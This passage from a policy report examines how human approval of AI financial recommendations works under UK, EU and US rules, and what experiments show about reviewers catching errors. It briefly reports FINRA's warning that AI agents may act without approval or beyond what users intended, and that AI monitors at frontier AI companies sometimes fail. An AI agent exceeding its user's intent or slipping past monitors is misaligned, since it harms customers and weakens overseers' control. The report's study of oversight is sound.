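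He did not recommend extending regulation to them straight away (Skadden, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026). According to Hughes's *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (2026), the FCA was still considering in September whether to hold the review. In October its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, accepted that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). She asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers. A disclaimer might make the customer reconsider the purchase, but it won't help her recover the £12,000 afterwards.

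She could try to sue the AI company. Mills suggests that consumer protection law may sometimes help, but he cites a Law Commission report that found the law's effectiveness depends on the context. In the EU, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a purely financial loss like hers. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. In the US, someone who sells personal investment advice normally has to register as an adviser, while a publisher of general commentary does not, and it is unclear which a chatbot resembles more.

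The table shows where she could take a claim.

| Where the recommendation came from | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated adviser | Free complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service; a compensation scheme if the firm has failed | Out-of-court dispute body or national courts | Usually FINRA arbitration against a broker; courts or arbitration against an adviser |
| Nobody: she chose it on a platform | Ombudsman, if the platform broke one of its own duties | Dispute body or courts, on the same condition | Usually FINRA arbitration, on the same condition |
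| General-purpose chatbot | Courts only | Mainly the courts, under national law | Courts or arbitration, depending on the terms of use |

The UK compensation scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice from a firm that has gone out of business. The equivalent EU and US schemes mainly replace money or investments missing from a failed firm, so they would not normally cover her loss. A £12,000 loss is well worth a free complaint, but it may not justify the cost of suing a large technology company.

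### EU rules on human involvement

A firm can meet all these suitability duties without having a person approve each portfolio. The rules on human involvement are separate, and most protect people from decisions others make about them.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is the standard example. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a recommended portfolio that the customer is free to turn down, because she makes that decision herself.

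In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

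The German banks in Züger and colleagues' interviews tell front-desk staff that they should generally reject applications the software marks red. If staff nearly always do so, a court could treat the red rating as the decision, even if an employee signs the letter.

Article 14 of the AI Act, a broader EU law, requires companies that build high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to override the system and stay aware of the risk of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

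They think the Act makes the wrong company responsible for preventing automation bias. The developer has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, while the lender using the system has to assign competent people to oversee it. But automation bias also depends on motivation and on how the work is organised. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the lender decides how much time an underwriter gets for each case.

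Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because often nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. An underwriter who approved a bad loan may have trusted the AI too much, or may have considered the loan carefully and still been wrong. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that the Act doesn't address how long one person can be expected to keep overseeing a system. It probably should, since the Chinese loan officers made worse decisions in the half hour before dinner.

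Article 14 doesn't apply to most product recommendations. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not recommending a portfolio, a savings account or the cheapest mortgage. A mortgage tool could still be high-risk if it also assesses whether the borrower is likely to repay. A customer who approves a recommendation isn't one of the Act's overseers either, because the Act's duties for users of AI exclude personal, non-professional use.

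The Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

Directive 2023/2673, on financial contracts made at a distance, applies more closely to the customer's situation. Since 19 June 2026, a consumer using a firm's online tools, such as a chatbot or robo-adviser, has had the right to ask for a human before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. In the example, she could have asked a person at the firm whether the portfolio made sense with a mortgage to repay. But she would have to know that she needed to ask, and the person might only explain the product. Other EU laws with their own rules on explaining particular products also take precedence over the directive, so it may add little for some investments and mortgages. The directive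 binds the firm selling the product, so it doesn't give her the right to speak to a human at the company behind a general-purpose chatbot.

### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, a firm must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated analysis of someone's personal data.

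UK firms have more freedom to automate than EU firms. They can generally make significant decisions without a human, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide a human on request. A lender could therefore stop having an underwriter check every application and keep a few underwriters for people who challenge the result.

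The Act doesn't specify how many minutes of review or how many overrides make human involvement meaningful, although ministers can make further rules. A high override rate would be a poor test. A court that considered only how closely people follow the AI could accept the German savings bank's experts, who often overruled the AI without improving on it. It could also be suspicious of Reviewer B, who approved most cases but caught most of the bad ones.

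The Consumer Duty does not require human approval. A firm has to show that its customers get good outcomes, and it could try to do that with or without an approval step. Mills thinks the Duty works well while AI supports a human's decision but less well once the human only approves what the AI has prepared, because firms then find it harder to show that customers understood. He expects the boundary of regulation to cause problems much earlier, when AI outside the FCA's remit starts comparing and ranking products.

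Mills would keep the existing framework and have the FCA explain how it applies. Under the Senior Managers Regime, for example, executives must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas they run. An executive in charge of mortgage advice might wonder whether having brokers sign every case is enough, or whether she must also test how many bad cases they miss. Mills recommends clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. He also wants firms to show how their controls work after launch, including how they detect an AI behaving outside its expected limits.

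The Mills Review didn't change the law, as Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* explains. Three months later, the FCA said it was building six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work, EconoTimes reports. The plans include a framework for how AI agents identify themselves, what authority customers can give them and who is accountable for what they do, but the FCA has set no deadline.

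The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also gives examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements. Firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. The examples may not settle the executive's question. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that they give little indication of what the regulator expects.

### AI agents under US rules

The US has no general federal right to have a human review an automated financial decision. A lender that turns someone down must give the reasons, but it doesn't have to have a person reconsider the decision. For investments, the main protection is still the duty of the broker or adviser who makes the recommendation. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making firms remove conflicts of interest from technology that steers investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

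FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or take several steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, restrict what agents can do, and track their actions, but it creates no new legal requirements. Brokers' existing duty to supervise their business applies whatever technology they use, but no FINRA rule requires a person to approve each of an agent's trades.

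The loss is harder to assign when a customer builds her own trading agent inside a broker's app, using another company's model, and the agent buys the 80% share portfolio. If the broker recommended the purchase, it had a duty to act in her best interest. If her own agent chose it, she may be in the same position as someone who bought without advice. The broker designed the app, the other company supplied the model and she wrote the instructions, so each could argue that one of the others made the choice.

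Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* traces the problem to an assumption in consumer finance law that a person starts each transaction. When an AI agent can start and finish one by itself, it is harder to say what the customer consented to and who is liable. Like Wagman, the organisation proposes a duty of loyalty. It adds a "duty of vigor", which would require the AI to point out useful rights and options as well as avoid harm. An AI under that duty should have told the woman to keep her mortgage money out of shares. The standard is voluntary, so she couldn't sue a company just for falling short of it.

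California has come closest to defining what a human reviewer must do. Its privacy rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, cover lending and some other financial services. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the AI's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, not just approve it. However, the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under a federal law, so the rules may not apply to many ordinary loans.

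### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to a failure can get the blame even if they had little power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

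One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people put down to operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and then gave them control at the worst moment.

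An adviser who signs off 40 AI-drafted portfolios a day could be blamed for the AI's mistakes. If the AI's summary leaves out a customer's mortgage and the customer loses money, the file will show the adviser's name and the time of approval, but probably not that the firm allowed ten minutes per case. Ben Green warned that blame would shift to human overseers of government algorithms in much the same way.

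Suitability law partly protects employed advisers because the customer's claim is normally against the firm. An employed adviser rarely pays the £12,000 personally, though they may lose their job. A self-employed adviser who bought the AI from a software company has less protection. They are the regulated firm, so they may have to compensate the customer even if they recover nothing from the supplier.

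Removing the reviewer's responsibility could make things worse, though. Corrêa and colleagues explain that liability serves to compensate victims and deter harm, and that nobody can sue an AI because it has no legal personality.

Some experimental evidence suggests that accountable people check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had participants monitor a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had not flagged and followed fewer of its wrong instructions than other participants did. But they could see the other instruments, so extra effort could reveal the aid's mistakes. An adviser who never receives the customer's mortgage details can check carefully and still miss the problem.

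Responsibility can also make reviewers too cautious. If a firm disciplines reviewers for approving a bad portfolio but never for rejecting a good one, their safest choice is to reject anything unusual. They would catch more bad recommendations but also reject many more good ones.

For the firm, the incentive depends on how often customers claim. Suppose 5% of an AI's portfolios are unsuitable, each one costs the customer £12,000, and spending an extra £30 per case would raise the detection rate from 10% to 60%. The extra care would prevent an average loss of:

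0.05 × (0.60 − 0.10) × £12,000 = £300 per case

The extra care costs £30 per case and prevents £300 of losses, but the firm saves money only when the customer would have claimed successfully. If 5% would have, the firm saves £15 per case. Leaving aside fines and reputational damage, the extra care pays for itself only if at least 10% would have claimed successfully. Many customers would blame the market and never complain. Wagman's proposal to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply would have the same problem, because somebody still has to notice the mistake and make a claim.

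The argument for holding the approver legally responsible is weaker when the customer is the only approver. She already stood to lose the £12,000, so legal responsibility gives her little extra reason to read the screen, and it gives the company less reason to improve the screen.

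## Which changes make human approval more effective

If legal responsibility doesn't get customers to read the screen, a company or regulator can try changing the approval step. Many of the proposed changes make people reject more recommendations, which helps only if enough of the additional rejected recommendations are unsuitable. Most tests of these changes were done outside finance, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. The tests are therefore a better guide to which changes are worth trying than to how much a change would help at a real lender.

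### Choosing before seeing the AI's advice

People who decide before seeing the AI's proposal have something to compare it with. An underwriter might read the file and write down the largest loan she would approve before she sees the AI's figure. If she writes £240,000 and the AI proposes £300,000, the gap gives her a reason to look again.

This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means keeping people from accepting advice quickly so that they think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to choose before seeing its suggestion, some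 had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This is a problem for customer approval, because the people most likely to approve a mortgage without much thought may be the ones an extra question helps least.

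Giving their own judgement before seeing the AI's did not stop the German bankers and the tumour experts from following many of its mistakes. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither can show whether deciding first helped.

Choosing first could also raise the false rejection rate, because people defend their first answer. Korean savers who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better than the AI's moved less towards the AI's portfolio than other savers did. Choosing first therefore suits professionals whose own judgement is good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends it for reviewers who can do the task unaided, and suggests recording how often their first judgement differs from the machine's.

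Most customers can't choose a mortgage from scratch, but they can say what they need. Before seeing any product, customers could state on screen whether they expect to move in the next five years. The screen could then show their answer beside the exit charge.

### A second option and the case against the first

When the screen shows only one mortgage, the customer has to find an alternative. In the earlier calculation, half of the borrowers who saw the exit charge and thought of their move still couldn't avoid the loss, because they had no other mortgage available. If the screen also offered the 5.2% mortgage without the charge, the share of borrowers who avoid the loss would double. With the clearer form, it would rise from 14% to 28%.

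The second option has to be one that some borrowers in similar circumstances should choose. Otherwise, a company could put a 7% mortgage beside the 5% fixed-rate one, which would make the 5% rate look like a bargain without giving the customer a useful choice.

The screen could also state the best reason to say no: "If you move within five years, leaving this mortgage could cost you £7,500." Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned an older OpenAI model and gave a final answer. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers had asked it directly.

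Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 75%. But the people who had read both arguments did clearly better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

They also moved less towards the AI's answers in general, and the study found no clear evidence that they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Reading both sides may simply have made them more doubtful. More doubt can help when the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, but it is less likely to help when only one mortgage in twenty is unsuitable.

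Across both groups, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions it had got right. The 37.5% overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A borrower could try the same thing by asking the AI when the mortgage it recommended would be a bad idea, then asking in a new conversation what someone who might move in two years should choose.

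Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning the AI well, but the bonus made no detectable difference. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a bonus combined with immediate feedback helped people reject far more wrong answers. The feedback may explain most of that improvement, but the two studies' tasks were too different to be sure.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research the AI's long answers online. Some also received the AI's guidance on how to check the answers, which gave them no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Giving customers a link to check a recommendation themselves could therefore make them more confident in a bad mortgage.

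The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had information the AI lacked, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve. That is probably true of medicine and law, but even a much better model can't account for a borrower's plan to move unless somebody supplies that information.

### Explanations

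A fuller explanation can make people worse at spotting errors. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the FCA, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit. Each person judged five decisions made with the help of an algorithm, three of which wrongly turned the applicant down. Participants earned money for correct judgements.

One group saw the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with earlier applicants. Another saw the facts the algorithm had used, how much each mattered and the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how many people in each group challenged the incorrect decisions.

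| The algorithm's error | Data only | Fullest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It had the wrong information about the applicant's debts | 92% | 92% |
| It relied on one fact and ignored the rest | 77% | 59% |
| It failed to consider important facts, such as a £280,000 income | 51% | 31% |

Both groups accepted about 95% of the correct decisions. The fullest explanation therefore made people less likely to catch wrong decisions without making them less likely to reject correct ones. People who saw it were also slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

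Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. There was more to read, so errors may have been harder to find. People may also have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. For example, if the explanation is that the AI chose the lowest five-year rate, a mortgage borrower may confirm that the rate is the lowest and never ask whether she wants a five-year fix.

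The experiment involved credit refusals, and most of the errors were detectable. People may be less willing to challenge a product that appeals to them. Still, the result fits earlier evidence that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. The Korean pension study found no clear benefit or harm from a general rationale.

Agents take more steps that need explaining. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps with summaries in between. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

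A list of assumptions still seems worth including on a mortgage screen, because only the borrower can check one like "assumes you will stay for five years." But the borrower has to check that assumption specifically, and "Are you happy to proceed?" is a generic check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent who felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

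### Delays and added friction

The FCA has tested whether extra steps make people think harder about high-risk investments. In *To certify or not to certify* (Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues, 2022), 8,094 people used a mock investment website. To see certain investments, they had to declare that they were wealthy or experienced enough. A separate survey suggested that only about 16% of them would qualify, yet just over half of those using the standard form said they did.

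The researchers then added obstacles one at a time. Yes/no boxes for each criterion cut the share of people who declared themselves eligible by about 5 percentage points. Adding boxes where people had to type evidence, such as their income, brought the total reduction to about 19 points. Simpler text, a 15-second delay and an extra page of risks produced no further reduction. Even with the best designs, at least 33% of people still declared themselves eligible, twice the share the survey suggested.

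It is hard to say how much of this was better judgement. If everyone who was eligible continued to certify, the share of ineligible people who certified fell from about 43% to 21%, which would be a big improvement. But many people dropped out when the form became harder, and the researchers counted them as not certifying. Some of them may have been eligible but annoyed by the form. If the boxes put off eligible and ineligible people equally, they reduced certification without improving judgement.

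Some people may also have lied to get through. At the end, an average of 6.5% of people in the groups that had to type evidence reported incomes above £72,000, compared with 2.5% in the separate survey.

A companion trial, *Pausing, reading, and reflecting* (Farghly, Hayes and colleagues, 2022), used a mock crowdfunding site. Short questions and answers about the risks improved people's understanding and made them less likely to recommend the investment to a friend. Adding tick boxes or making people type how much they were prepared to lose had no further effect. In *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022), the FCA's researchers suggest that the information may already have made people stop and think, and note that nobody was risking their own savings.

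The FCA's 2022 rules include a much longer pause. For investments such as cryptoassets and shares in unlisted companies, a firm can't show a customer an offer they can act on until 24 hours after the customer asks for it. Capital Law's *New rules on financial promotion of high-risk investments* explains that the firm must then ask whether the customer wants to leave or continue. The firm must also assess whether the customer understands the product, according to the FCA's *Expanding Consumer Access to Investments* (2025). A customer who fails this assessment twice must wait at least 24 hours before each further attempt.

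A one-day wait gives people time to talk to their partner, get another quote or remember that they need the money for a house. The trials tested only a 15-second wait, so they can't show how much the longer one helps. The FCA's survey results aren't encouraging. In 2024, 26% of people with high-risk investments said they had little or no willingness to take risks, compared with 23% in 2022. Many of them may have bought before the rules changed, or bought products the rules don't cover. But Burness Paull's *Expanding consumer access to investments* reports that only one in five remembered being asked, the last time they invested, which category of investor they were. In December 2025 the FCA asked for views on whether these rules needed changing.

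AI agents could also make much of this friction useless, because an agent can tick boxes, type in an income and wait a day with almost no effort. If it handles the form and brings the customer back for a fingerprint, the delay passes without anyone reflecting. The pause would have to come after the customer sees the proposal and before they can accept it.

### A second AI that checks the first

A second AI can read every file without getting tired. It might notice that an application gives an income of £62,000 when the payslips add up to £26,000. Mills describes systems in which several agents divide up a task and check each other's work. AI companies already use AI to monitor their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI does most of the reviewing at these companies and passes possible problems to people, but that some activity goes unmonitored and the monitors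 sometimes fail.

The second AI helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both use the same model and the same file, they may miss the same problems, and neither can find a fact that isn't in the file. Suppose 50 of 1,000 mortgages are unsuitable, 30 because they contradict something in the file and 20 because of plans the customer never mentioned. If the second AI catches 90% of the 30, or 27, and wrongly flags 3% of the suitable mortgages, a broker receives about 55 flagged cases, nearly half of them unsuitable. Reviewing these is a much better use of the broker's time than reading all 1,000.

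But 23 unsuitable mortgages get through, and for 20 of them the customer is the only person who could spot the problem. If the approval screen says "independently checked", the customer may look less carefully, as they might when a broker has signed off.

The checker also needs testing. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure developed for scientific work. A person establishes the right answer independently, inserts one error and gives the result to the AI, sometimes with a neutral request and sometimes with an instruction to look for mistakes. The tester then has to locate the fault using quoted evidence and a fresh calculation. For a mortgage, the tester could alter the income in a sound application and see whether the AI points to the payslip. An AI that replies "please verify the income" on every file would have a high detection rate but be useless.

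### Saving attention for large or irreversible decisions

Mills's suggestion to match human control to the stakes makes sense if human attention is limited. Suppose a firm has 100 hours a week to review 900 savings transfers and 100 mortgages, and 5% of the AI's recommendations in each group are unsuitable. An unsuitable transfer costs £20 before someone reverses it, and an unsuitable mortgage costs £5,000.

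If reviewers divide their time evenly, they have six minutes per case. If they catch 30% of the bad recommendations in that time, they save about £270 on transfers and £7,500 on mortgages. If they ignore the transfers and spend an hour on each mortgage, and this raises their detection rate to 60%, they save £15,000. These figures leave out false rejections, and the 60% is an assumption. When the client's plans aren't in the file, the extra 54 minutes will help only if the broker uses some of that time to ring the client.

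Sorting cases by the size of the possible loss is safer than relying on the AI to flag the difficult ones. As with the German lenders' green lights, a bad case marked as easy may never reach an expert. A firm could reduce this risk by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases it would normally let through without expert review.

AI systems also differ in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases, but only 29.6% of another's, to reach the same 76% reliability target. Without review, the systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. A firm that chose between them on accuracy alone could pay for about a third more review.

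Small decisions can add up. A £400 monthly transfer is easy to approve and easy to reverse, but after three years it has moved £14,400. It would make sense to ask the customer about the first transfer, then ask again only when the total passes a set amount or their income falls.

### Planting known mistakes

Any of these changes might not work at a particular firm, but the firm can test each one by planting mistakes in the AI's recommendations and counting how many its reviewers catch.

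1. Experts prepare realistic cases in which the AI's recommendation is definitely unsuitable, and agree on the reason.
2. The firm mixes them into the normal queue, where they look like any other case.
3. Separate software holds a hidden list of the planted cases and blocks them after the reviewer decides, so no application, payment or letter goes out even if the reviewer approves.
4. The firm records whether the reviewer rejected the recommendation, corrected it fully, changed it slightly or let it through.
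5. The reviewer learns soon afterwards that the case was a test and what was wrong with it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar test for AI companies and says that none has published one for its human reviewers. The test would also measure how long people take to notice and fix a problem. That matters for a bank that reviews only exceptions, because catching a bad transfer is of little use after the money has left. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, calls for direct evidence that human review works, as it does for other controls.

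Suppose a lender plants 100 unsuitable mortgages and its brokers catch 40. The estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.096

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. This estimate is precise enough to show that the brokers miss many of the planted cases, but not to choose between two screens. If brokers caught 40 out of 100 with one screen and 50 out of 100 with another, the difference could easily be luck. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the lender would need nearly 400 planted cases for each screen.

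The lender also needs the false rejection rate, because without it the lender could badly misjudge whether the approval step is worth having. It can measure this rate with real cases that experts have already confirmed are suitable. If brokers reject 10 out of 200, the rate is 5%, with a range of about 2% to 8%. If 5% of the mortgages the AI recommends are unsuitable, a catch saves £5,000, a false rejection costs £1,000 and a review costs £10, then the central estimates give a net benefit of about £42 per mortgage. With the catch rate and false rejection rate both at the bad end of their ranges, the review loses about £11 per mortgage.

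The result also depends on which mistakes the experts plant. In the FCA's experiment, people caught wrong data far more often than they noticed that the algorithm had ignored important facts. A lender that planted mostly typing errors would therefore get a misleadingly high score. It should report each kind of error separately, including errors that the broker can find only by asking the client a question.

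Planting too many unsuitable test cases would distort the result, because brokers would probably become more alert. Adding 100 to a batch of 1,000 that already contains 50 raises the unsuitable share from 5% to nearly 14%. Adding 100 to a batch of 10,000 with the same initial share raises it only to about 6%.

Testing may improve the reviewers, because it gives them feedback they otherwise seldom get. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment that Walter and two colleagues ran on people using a biased algorithm. An explanation helped more of them recognise the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions. A broker who learns the same day that she missed an exit charge can look for one the next day.

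### Should the law require these tests?

Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, wanted the EU's AI Act to require evidence of this kind. He argued that the draft Act relied on people to prevent harm although research showed they often couldn't. Under his proposal, companies would have to test, for every high-risk use, whether people can judge the AI's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest test would compare results with and without human oversight. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, he called for randomised controlled trials as part of the checks that high-risk systems already have to pass.

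He thinks people can catch an algorithm's errors, and cites a study of a real workplace in which staff overruled many of them. He disagrees with researchers who would abandon oversight altogether. The tests would show where oversight works.

He is less consistent about what should follow a failed test. The policy brief suggests that the law should limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm, which could mean letting the AI act alone. The magazine article says that if human oversight can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. For mortgages, the choice should depend on how the AI compares with brokers. If the AI recommends fewer unsuitable mortgages than brokers do, and their review doesn't improve its recommendations, removing the review could help customers. If the AI is worse than the brokers, the lender should stop using it.

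The final Act doesn't require the trials Walter proposed. In the UK, the Consumer Duty already requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand their communications. Asking a firm to test whether its approval step stops unsuitable sales would be a fairly natural extension. Planted cases would also avoid an enforcement problem that Laux and Ruschemeier raised, because the correct decision is known in advance.

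Small firms can reasonably object to the cost. If preparing and reviewing 300 test cases costs £21,000, a lender with 40,000 mortgages a year pays about 53p per mortgage, but a broker with 400 clients pays more than £52 per client. The broker also couldn't hide 300 tests among 400 real cases. Small firms could share a set of cases, or the software supplier could run the tests across all of its clients.

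Brokers may learn to recognise the test cases that contain planted mistakes. Invented clients might have no earlier emails, or their files might be suspiciously tidy. Brokers would then catch planted mistakes and miss real ones, so the measured detection rate would rise without making customers safer. Test cases built from old files, with the personal details changed, would be harder to spot. A lender could also have experts recheck a random sample of real approvals. If brokers catch 80% of the planted mistakes but the experts keep finding bad mortgages among the approvals, the test is flawed.

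If the law set a pass mark for catching planted mistakes, firms would have a reason to plant easy ones, so an outside body should probably choose the test cases. Employees should know that testing happens, even if they don't know when.

Testing customers with deliberately bad recommendations is much harder to justify than testing brokers, because brokers are paid to check recommendations and customers come for help. A customer who receives a bad mortgage proposal may stop looking elsewhere, miss a deadline for a good rate or tell her family she has found a mortgage, even if the software blocks the application. A safer method is to pay people to use the real screen with invented finances, much as the FCA did in its trials, although they will care less than they would about their own money.

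A bank could also ask its own customers to volunteer for a year in which a few of the proposals they see will be tests. It would keep the tests away from urgent decisions and reveal each one as soon as the customer presses "approve" or "decline". Volunteers will probably read more carefully because they know tests are coming, so the bank should expect its other customers to catch fewer mistakes.
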